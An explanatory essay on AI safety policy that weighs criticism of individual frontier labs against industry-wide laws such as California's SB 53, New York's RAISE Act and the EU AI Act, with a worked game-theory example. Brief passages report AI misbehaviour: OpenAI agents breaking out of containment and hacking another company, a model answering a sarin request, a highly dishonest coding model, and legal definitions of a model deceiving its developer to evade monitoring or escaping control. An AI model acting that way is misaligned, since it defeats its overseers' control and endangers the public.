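# Industry-wide regulation as a way out of choosing which AI labs to criticize

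## The choice that regulation is meant to remove

A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable general AI models, including those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Many researchers, and several of the companies' chief executives, believe that models of this kind could do catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting outside human control. Until recently, no law specified what a developer had to test before a release or when it had to hold a model back. People who want AI developed more safely have therefore relied mostly on public criticism. They grade the companies, write open letters, and complain when a company's conduct does not match its safety documents.

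The AI developers most likely to change something in response to criticism tend to be the ones already doing more about safety than their rivals, while those doing the least often do not reply. Because critics have limited time and public attention, they have to choose between pressing the companies most likely to respond and pressing those that most need to improve.

### Careful developers and laggards

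Here, a careful developer is one that publishes and follows more safety practices than its rivals and tends to respond to criticism. A laggard does less than its rivals on a particular practice. The fullest public evidence for these labels comes from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese firms Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, failed, as did DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

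The highest grade was a C+, so even the top-ranked company is "careful" only in a loose sense. The ranking also changes. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. OpenAI has the best marks for risk assessment and Anthropic has the best in the other five domains, though the reviewers still faulted Anthropic for some of its military work. The graders also have a point of view. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), pointed out that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its worries. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to build in their own controls.

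The index also gives a rough idea of which companies listen to outside reviewers. The institute sent a survey to all nine companies, and the four that did not complete it (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have the four lowest scores. This is partly circular, since taking part in the survey is one of the 37 indicators and a company's answers give the reviewers more to credit. But that one indicator cannot explain the gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 on a scale that goes up to 4.3.

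### The case for each target

The case for pressing careful developers starts with the chance that they will respond. These companies employ people who share the critics' worries, and they publish long documents that outsiders can use to check their conduct. If one of them makes a concession, others may follow. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its safety policy, said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one in 2023. This is the company's account of its own influence, and the timing alone does not prove that its policy caused the others, but critics would hope for this kind of effect.

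Criticizing one lab can put it at a competitive disadvantage. If critics persuade one developer to hold a model back for three months of extra testing and its rivals make no such promise, customers and recruits may go to the rivals, and the most influential company may then be one that tests less. Publicity can do similar damage even without a delay, because a company that publishes its own failings gives critics more to quote than one that publishes nothing. Other firms can conclude that they should publish less. Nobody knows how large these effects are, and the people who assert them most confidently tend to run the companies that would be harmed.

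Pressing laggards avoids this problem. If xAI or DeepSeek starts testing more thoroughly, the careful companies lose nothing and may gain a little. Laggards also have more to fix, and one weak developer can undo some of the others' caution, since a user refused by one chatbot can try another. But critics have less leverage over laggards. A company with few safety staff has few insiders to take up a complaint, a company that has promised little has few commitments critics can hold it to, and a Chinese developer has little reason to care what campaigners in London or San Francisco think of it.

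Some critics reject the idea that the better-behaved company has earned gentler treatment. The activist Holly Elmore's *Anthropic delenda est* opens with a question people ask her, "Why are you attacking Anthropic if there are more evil AI companies?" She replies that a developer with a reputation for responsibility makes the whole industry harder to oppose, because people hesitate to condemn a field that seems to contain good actors. She adds that if campaigners brought down xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but spared Anthropic, they would have won the race for Anthropic. That worry matters only if campaigners can bring a company down, and they have not come close. Her point about reputation is harder to dismiss. If she is right, going easy on the best developer also makes the industry harder to oppose, a harm that critics will miss if they think only about competition.

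### Promises without legal force

Whichever company critics choose, they usually point to a promise that it broke or never made. A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a developer has no legal duty to make. Governments secured the best-known ones. In July 2023, the Biden White House obtained promises from several leading companies, including one to publish safety reports on major new models. On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen firms from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks, to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below those thresholds.

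Anthropic gives several reasons for restricting itself through its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. It hoped that a written rule would force its teams to finish safeguards before a launch. It wanted rivals to copy the policy, in what it called a "race to the top", and thought that reaching a danger threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. It also expected that no single firm could manage some of the later safeguards alone, and that governments would have stepped in by then. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, argues, less flatteringly, that the policy made it socially acceptable for Anthropic's employees to work there and relieved them of pressure from sceptics.

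Two episodes show what happens when critics hold developers to such promises, one with a laggard and one with a careful developer.

xAI is the laggard in safety reporting. It had signed the Seoul commitments, yet in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers normally publish with a new model. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless", and xAI did not answer a reporter's questions about it, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

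About six weeks after the release, on 20 August 2025, xAI published a *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and a risk management framework. The blog ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, judged that the framework would reduce risk very little. Its only numerical test for the danger of losing control of a model was that the model lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. A week later xAI released a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. It said the result raised no serious concern in a model for programmers, though the framework contained no such exception, as the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* records. xAI did improve a little. The same review found that Grok 4 still answered a direct request for how to make sarin after the new documents appeared,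 but stopped doing so some days later. On 31 December 2025 xAI (2025) replaced the framework with a new one, in which it declared that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI, which took effect the next day.

The careful developer is Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had ready. On 1 April the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises people had relied on and made it harder to build trust between labs and governments, though he thanked it for announcing the change openly and in advance.

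Anthropic revised the policy the next day, too soon to be replying to that post. Anthropic (2026) credited unnamed readers with spotting unclear language and said more plainly that the company could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. Later in April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. Neither change restored the pledge, and in July the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that Anthropic reverse the decision.

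Two cases are too few to support a strong conclusion, but they do not fit a simple division between companies that listen to critics and companies that do not. Anthropic engaged with its critics, clarified its wording, added some oversight and kept the decision they objected to. xAI publicly ignored the complaint, then produced thin versions of roughly the documents critics had said were missing. Careful developers are easier to talk to, but they may be nearly as hard as anyone else to persuade to stop when rivals do not, which is the step that would hurt them most.

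Anthropic's defence of its policy change is worth considering because it leads to the argument for legislation. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change inside the company, stresses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy always allowed for revision if rivals did not hold back. He also concedes that the policy gave people the impression of a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that. The company's reasons included slow government action and safeguards that one firm could not build alone. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

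Critics had doubted voluntary promises well before this. On the day of the Seoul announcement, Computer Weekly asked the British government when it would make such commitments mandatory. Its article, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), also cited a Politico report that three of four developers had yet to give Britain's AI safety institute the early access to models they had agreed to give. A reader's comment on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter says that the Politico article contained several inaccuracies. Whether or not it did, the voluntary system was weak because nobody had a duty to show that a company had kept its word, which left outsiders with no easy way to settle the matter.

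A company could also decline to sign a voluntary commitment, as xAI did with the White House commitments, or sign and then publish nothing. The main weakness was that a promise that costs money is hard to keep when rivals have not made it. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, some of them citing competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But no company has offered to go first, and all three make their support conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries stopping together on terms that each can verify.

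### A law in place of a target

If no developer will hold back alone, a campaign can stop choosing among developers and press legislators for a rule that binds them all. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, blamed the companies' poor grades on a lack of regulation when Fortune (2025) covered the previous edition of the index. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. Elmore, who thinks Anthropic may be the worst developer, wants regulation and a pause for every frontier developer. People who disagree sharply about which company to blame can therefore support the same bill. A law would also, in principle, keep a careful developer from losing ground to its rivals, because they would have the same duty.

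Legislators have already produced several such measures, and four of them recur in what follows:

- European Union: the AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, with duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025.
- California: SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026.
- New York: the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).
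- Illinois: SB 315, a measure of the state legislature's 2025–2026 session.

It is unclear whether laws like these would end the critics' dilemma. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an earlier warning that even regulation might prove too hard to enforce across the board, so that responsible companies comply and the others carry on as before. That would recreate the original problem, which could also return at earlier stages. Campaigners have to persuade legislators that companies will not behave well voluntarily, which is difficult without naming those that haven't. Companies lobby over the text, which covers some developers and leaves out others. The law then takes months or years to come into effect, after which somebody has to decide whose conduct to examine first.

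## How a binding rule is supposed to remove the choice

The main argument for a law is that it would remove the competitive disadvantage that makes critics hesitate to pressure a careful developer. Lawmakers, activists and some of the companies make this argument, though they do not all want the same thing from a law.

### Who makes the argument

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before California's governor signed it. Anthropic (2025) warned that without the bill, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes "in order to compete". The bill would make disclosure mandatory for all of them, creating what the company called a level playing field. Anthropic also said that the bill would formalise what it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were already doing. On this account, the law mainly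 keeps careful developers from cutting back and does little to make them do more than they have already chosen to do.

SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and an executive pointed to competitors that were racing ahead. This does not refute the 2025 argument, because SB 53 is a disclosure law and contains no duty to pause, but it suggests that a law that puts competitors on equal terms in one practice leaves the competitive pressure on all their other practices unchanged.

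Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, used the same phrase as Anthropic. His office's press release, *What They Are Saying*, lists Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had promised to test their models, and presents the bill as a way to codify such promises "to establish a level playing field". Codifying promises has a political advantage, since a company can hardly call a duty unreasonable after volunteering for it, but it also means that legislators start from a list the companies drew up. In the same release, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell argues more simply that AI companies face fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops. His argument doesn't depend on competition and would apply even if there were only one AI company.

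Some activists go further and call it futile to ask one company to hold back alone, because a rival would take its place and leave the world hardly any safer. Investors and suppliers of computing power add to the problem, because they fund frontier models in the hope of profit and can move their money to a firm that promises more of it. These activists want to put the pressure on governments, and they would judge a company mainly by whether it lobbies for or against regulation. That still ranks companies, so some of the original choice remains. The claim of futility is also too strong. Critics have won small concessions from individual companies, such as xAI's belated safety documents, though they have had much less success with expensive ones.

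The argument also has supporters who distrust the companies making it. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing the manifestos of technology executives, agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that regulation changes what the market rewards and punishes, and that a few unencumbered companies racing for market share are "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

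### From disclosure to a common pace

The companies asked for more regulation during 2026. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the transparency laws his company had backed in California, New York and Illinois were no longer enough. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block any model that failed. He compared this to the way the US Federal Aviation Administration has to approve aircraft.

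In July, 1,171 people working at frontier AI companies asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company, and each country, is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording (*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

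On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that AI which speeds up the building of AI requires "more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do, covering only the handful of well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, and called for governments to share a standard for when development should slow or stop. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described this as a reversal, since OpenAI had lobbied against some of the state bills it now endorsed, and reported the accusation that the companies want rules that protect their dominance.

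A few days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which sorts its proposals by how many parties have to act together. The first is for each company to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic committed to this on its own and called on governments to require its competitors to do the same. The second is common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. All the frontier companies in democratic countries would have to take part, and Amodei expects parts of the proposal to need government support for legal reasons. Competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. The third would need authoritarian governments to take part as well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed a federal framework but said that companies should start without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption, according to NDTV Profit's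 *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the pace of the whole field. He warns that the defection of a single company could endanger everyone, however careful the others are (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Some legislators thought the proposal did not go far enough. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that humans cannot control, replied that laws were better than blog posts (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

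### Two developers and a penalty

In an invented example, two developers, Alder and Birch, each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly or skip the tests. Alder responds to criticism and Birch ignores it. The numbers are profits in arbitrary units.

| | Birch tests | Birch skips |
|---|---|---|
| Alder tests | Alder 50, Birch 50 | Alder 35, Birch 60 |
| Alder skips | Alder 60, Birch 35 | Alder 45, Birch 45 |

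With no law and no criticism, if Birch tests, Alder earns 60 by skipping and 50 by testing. If Birch skips, Alder earns 45 by skipping and 35 by testing. Skipping pays 10 more either way, and the same holds for Birch, so both skip and earn 45. Each would have earned 50 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

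Now critics start a campaign that lowers Alder's earnings by 12 whenever it skips testing, through lost recruits, lower staff morale and bad press. Birch ignores the campaign. If Birch tests, Alder earns 48 by skipping (60 minus 12) and 50 by testing. If Birch skips, Alder earns 33 by skipping (45 minus 12) and 35 by testing, so Alder tests either way. When Alder tests, Birch still earns 60 by skipping and 50 by testing, so it skips. Alder ends with 35 and Birch with 60. The campaign has raised the number of developers that test from none to one, but Alder, the company that responded to it, now earns 10 less than before, while Birch earns 15 more.

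Suppose instead that a law penalises any developer that skips testing. Its effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the developer has to pay it. A fine of 24 with an even chance of paying gives an expected penalty of 12. Both firms now face the choice that only Alder faced before. If the other firm tests, skipping earns 48 and testing earns 50. If the other firm skips, skipping earns 33 and testing earns 35. Both firms therefore test, and each earns 50. Any expected penalty above 10 would have the same effect, because a firm gains 10 by skipping before the penalty is counted.

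A campaign of criticism that cost every firm 12, including Birch, would have had the same result as the law. The law's advantage is that it also affects a company that does not care what critics think of it.

Exempting Birch removes that advantage. Alder still faces a penalty of 12 for skipping testing, so it still tests. Birch faces no penalty, so it compares 60 with 50 and skips. Alder earns 35 and Birch 60, the same result as the one-sided campaign, except that the legislature has now put Alder at a disadvantage.

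If the duty applies to Birch again but the chance of paying the fine of 24 falls to one in twelve, the expected penalty is only 2. A firm whose rival tests then earns 58 by skipping the tests and 50 by running them, and a firm whose rival skips earns 43 by skipping and 35 by testing. Both firms skip again and earn 43 each, slightly less than with no law. If critics keep up their campaign against Alder, Alder tests alone and earns 35, while Birch pays its 2 and earns 58. The gap between them is then 23, instead of 25 without the penalty.

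Alder and Birch could agree to test without any law, but in a single round the agreement would fail, since each would still gain 10 by breaking it. Over many rounds it might hold. Suppose Birch breaks the agreement and Alder skips testing from then on. Birch gains 10 once, by earning 60 instead of 50, and loses 5 in every later round, by earning 45 instead of 50. Birch does better by keeping the agreement if it values each round at more than two-thirds of the one before it. So competitors can sometimes restrain one another if each can see what the other is doing and cares enough about the future. AI developers may meet neither condition. Outsiders struggle to see a company's internal tests, a problem that embedded evaluators are meant to solve. And a company that believes a short lead could prove decisive will give later rounds little weight, even if it lets evaluators in.

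The example also assumes that careful conduct earns nothing by itself, which Amodei disputes. He describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If a reputation for testing were worth more than 10 to Alder in recruits and customers, Alder would test even without a law or critics. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Nobody outside the companies has measured any of this.

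Anthropic's conduct gives a rough idea of how much delay a company will accept on its own. It now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable successors, while Amodei floated a wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation that would bind everyone. The difference is about what the level-playing-field argument would predict, though the figures come from one company. Anthropic also put off training its next model from November to January without any rival doing the same, a bigger sacrifice than the simple example allows for. Such a sacrifice is easier for a company in the lead.

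### What the argument needs

If the example is roughly right, a law removes the competitive handicap only when four things are true:

- It covers every developer whose skipping would hurt the developers that test.
- It requires the same substance from each of them.
- The expected penalty is larger than the gain from skipping.
- The law arrives before the advantage has become permanent, and it stays in force.

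A rule can cover enough developers to keep competition fair and still leave the public at risk. Fair competition requires covering the developers that take business or staff from the careful ones, so a start-up that does not compete with them can be exempt without affecting Alder. Safety requires covering the developers whose models could do serious harm, which may include a small or foreign firm that competes with nobody in California. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this problem when it endorsed SB 53, noting that a threshold based on training computation might miss some powerful models. More demanding rules also need to cover more developers. Exempting a foreign rival hardly matters if the rule only requires publishing a safety document, but it matters a great deal if the rule slows research for months while Chinese developers carry on. Amodei proposes pairing domestic rules with export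 controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, so that the lead over China survives the delay.

The second condition is the easiest to miss, because a law can use the same wording for every company and still demand different things of them. If the duty is to write a safety plan and follow it, Birch can write an undemanding plan, comply fully, and still keep most of the 10 that testing would have cost, leaving Alder close to 35. Mowshowitz raises this problem about the risk reports that Amodei wants to make compulsory. He does not know how anyone would specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and he adds that Anthropic could game one too. As evidence, he cites the separate compliance framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. Writing two documents breaks no rule, but it shows how even a careful developer can keep its legal duty separate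 from its real practice. Rules that specify the tests would close this gap, but they would also fix methods that may soon be out of date. Anthropic preferred SB 53's disclosure duties to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, the earlier California bill that the governor vetoed.

In its June 2026 legislative proposal, Anthropic asked for enforcement "with teeth", including the power to block a dangerous model. If regulators notice in time, blocking a release removes the whole gain from breaking the rule, so nobody has to calculate that gain, as they would to set a large enough fine. SB 53 relies instead on civil penalties that California's attorney general pursues.

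A weak penalty could still matter if the law makes criticism work better. The researcher Jessica Newman, also quoted in the Wiener release, expects SB 53 to produce public information that helps to reveal threats early. Suppose that Birch has to publish its test results, and that it loses 9 from embarrassment when critics, customers or insurers see that it skipped testing. The expected fine of 2 brings the total loss to 11, which is enough to deter it. On this view, deterrence depends on both the law and the critics. But it works only if Birch minds embarrassment at least a little, and the original problem was companies that seemed not to.

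The Boeing 737 Max shows how much checking matters, even under binding rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the plane as a failure of self-regulation, because Boeing hid its limitations under pressure to catch up with Airbus. But the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the plane, leaving part of the work to Boeing's own employees. The disaster therefore counts against loosely checked rules at least as much as against voluntary promises, which is awkward for Amodei, since he takes that agency as his model.

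Delay matters in the example because each round in which Alder tests and Birch doesn't widens the gap between them by 25. If a law takes four rounds to arrive, Birch is 100 ahead and can spend the money on computing power and staff. The law then gives both companies the same duties, but Birch is now the richer one. Amodei has a related worry, that AI could go from novelty to world-changing power in the several years Congress can take to act. In a September passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that passing laws takes time, so companies should set standards together in the meantime. That leaves the careful developer relying on voluntary restraint until a law passes. A law that might not survive creates a milder form of the same problem, because a developer that expects repeal has less reason to hire testers and more reason to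 wait.

### Pressing firms and pressing legislatures

Other movements have faced this choice, and economists have built models of it. In *Private Politics* (2003), the political economist David Baron used the title phrase for conflicts that activists and companies fight through publicity, boycotts and bargaining, without relying on law or government. Public politics is the same contest carried into legislatures, agencies and courts. Baron had already argued in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001) that a campaign against one firm raises that firm's costs and shifts the competitive positions of the others in the industry. Critics of AI companies fear the second effect when they hesitate to press the most responsive company.

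Baron and Daniel Diermeier's *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (2007) examines how activists choose targets. It describes a campaign as a demand, a promised reward for complying, and a threat of harm for refusing. The company gives in when refusing would cost it more than complying. Activists with limited resources should therefore favour companies that are easy to hurt and can comply at low cost. In the example, that means Alder, because the threatened harm of 12 exceeds the 10 it would cost to comply, while the threat would not hurt Birch at all. In the model, companies can also act in advance to make themselves less attractive targets, including by managing their reputations. Worryingly, this implies that a company can gain from appearing unwilling to give in. xAI's silence over Grok 4 would fit that strategy, but it would also fit a company with few people to answer questions.

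These models fit some industries better than AI. They are about whether the target changes, which makes sense in many familiar campaigns, because a factory that stops dumping waste leaves a cleaner river whatever the other factories do. The same reasoning applies if each careless AI developer adds its own separate risk, so getting Alder to test is worth something even if Birch doesn't. But if a single careless model is enough to cause the catastrophe, Alder's tests achieve very little. Amodei's remark about the defection of one company fits this second case. How much good a campaign against a single developer can do depends heavily on which case is closer to the truth. Both probably apply to some extent, since someone seeking help with a weapon can use whichever chatbot has the weakest safeguards, while other dangers arise inside a particular laboratory. The models also depend on activists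 being able to tell whether a company has complied, which is far easier with waste pipes than with tests inside a laboratory.

Baron and Diermeier observed that activist groups had increasingly given up on public politics and turned to companies, the opposite of the shift proposed for AI. This suggests that experienced campaigners often find companies easier to influence than governments, but it does not by itself show that legislation is a mistake for AI, where the competitive handicap may be larger.

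A second body of work shows that voluntary restraint and legislation interfere with each other. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled companies that restrain themselves to head off a law. Citizens have to spend money and effort to organise for legislation, so an industry can do just enough voluntarily that a campaign is no longer worth the trouble. They found support in data on toxic chemicals, which showed companies cutting their releases where growing membership of conservation groups made regulation more likely. In their model the bargain can leave everyone better off because it avoids a political fight. That result depends on companies continuing to restrain themselves after the threat has faded, which is where the voluntary commitments of AI developers have been weakest. A campaign for an AI law may therefore change companies'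 conduct without producing the law, or may collect promises that lead legislators to relax too early.

The two routes can also help each other. In the example, before any criticism, both developers earn 45 and would earn 50 under an effective law, so both have a reason to support it. Once critics have pushed Alder into testing alone, Alder earns 35 and Birch earns 60. Alder would then gain 15 from the law and has a stronger reason to lobby for it, while Birch would lose 10 and has a reason to fight it. Anthropic looks to be in Alder's position, since it accepted embedded evaluators itself and then called for governments to impose them on its competitors. That call need not be cynical, because a company that sincerely wanted the practice to spread would ask for the same thing.

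## What the rules require of each developer

Whether a law puts competitors on equal terms depends on what it requires of each one. California's SB 53 is the best place to start, because it is already in force and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

### The duties in SB 53

Most of the act's duties are in the State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large frontier developer, meaning one with yearly revenue above $500 million, has to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten matters:

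- how it uses national and international standards and the industry's best practices
- the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
- the safeguards it applies when its assessments find such a risk
- how it reviews those assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it widely in-house
- its use of outside assessors
- when and how it updates the framework
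- how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering
- how it spots and responds to critical safety incidents
- the internal governance that makes sure all of this happens
- the risks of using its own models internally, including a model that gets around human oversight

The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. Its full text, copied in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's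 or user's control. A framework can therefore leave out fraud, discrimination and harm to children.

The company has to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. As written, the rule lets the company release a model under the changed framework before publishing the change.

When a developer releases a new frontier model, it also has to publish a transparency report. For frontier developers below the revenue line, this is little more than a product description: a website, a way to get in touch, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers also have to summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments done under their framework, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to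 follow the framework. The summaries cover only assessments that the framework calls for, so a company whose framework requires few will have little to summarise. A company can also truthfully report that no outside evaluators took part.

A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, so the act also covers internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

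All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, have to report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is hurt as a result
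- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Three of the four items require actual harm, which excludes many incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Such a break-in would qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the last item describes, or if they had caused catastrophic damage. California's expert advisers evidently thought the definition was too narrow. Their November report calls for disclosure rules to cover loss-of-control events like this one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026).

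Finally, the act prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

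The act does not specify how much testing is enough. Shortly before the bill passed, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote an analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025). The analysis explained that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

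### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same general plan as California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws together as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The clearest difference between California's law and New York's is how long a developer has to report an incident.

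| Law | Safety document | Incident reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developer writes, publishes and follows its own framework | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer writes and publishes its own safety protocols | Within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
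| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, on the same general model | Required | Enacted by October 2026 |

New York's shorter deadline will in practice reach beyond the state, because a company that has to report an incident to New York within three days gains little from waiting another twelve to tell California. But New York and Illinois follow California's approach to who decides what counts as safe enough, and all three start from a document that the developer writes.

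### The European Union

The EU's AI Act spells out more of the requirements in the law itself. Article 53 imposes four duties on every provider, large or small, of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to regulators on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

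Article 55 adds further duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable ones. Their providers have to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. SB 53 would let a company write that it does little adversarial testing, provided that this was true, whereas Article 55 requires the company to do the testing.

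"State of the art" is still a loose phrase, and the Code of Practice is meant to make it concrete. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright help all providers meet Article 53. The third chapter, on safety and security, concerns only the few companies with duties under Article 55. It names four dangers that every signatory has to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory then defines tiers of risk for each danger and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, so it still has a large say in how much risk is allowed.

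Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Kroet (2025) reported 26 for Euronews at the launch, and the Commission's list gives no reason for the difference. None of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai) has signed.

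Two American developers, xAI and Meta, have not signed the full Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other adequate means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. It criticized the rest of the Code as "overreach", according to TechInformed. Meta refused the whole Code in 2025, complaining that it restricted innovation, and still had not signed in October 2026, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026). In July 2026 Meta did sign a different EU code, as announced in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), but that code covers the labelling of AI-generated content, not catastrophic risk.

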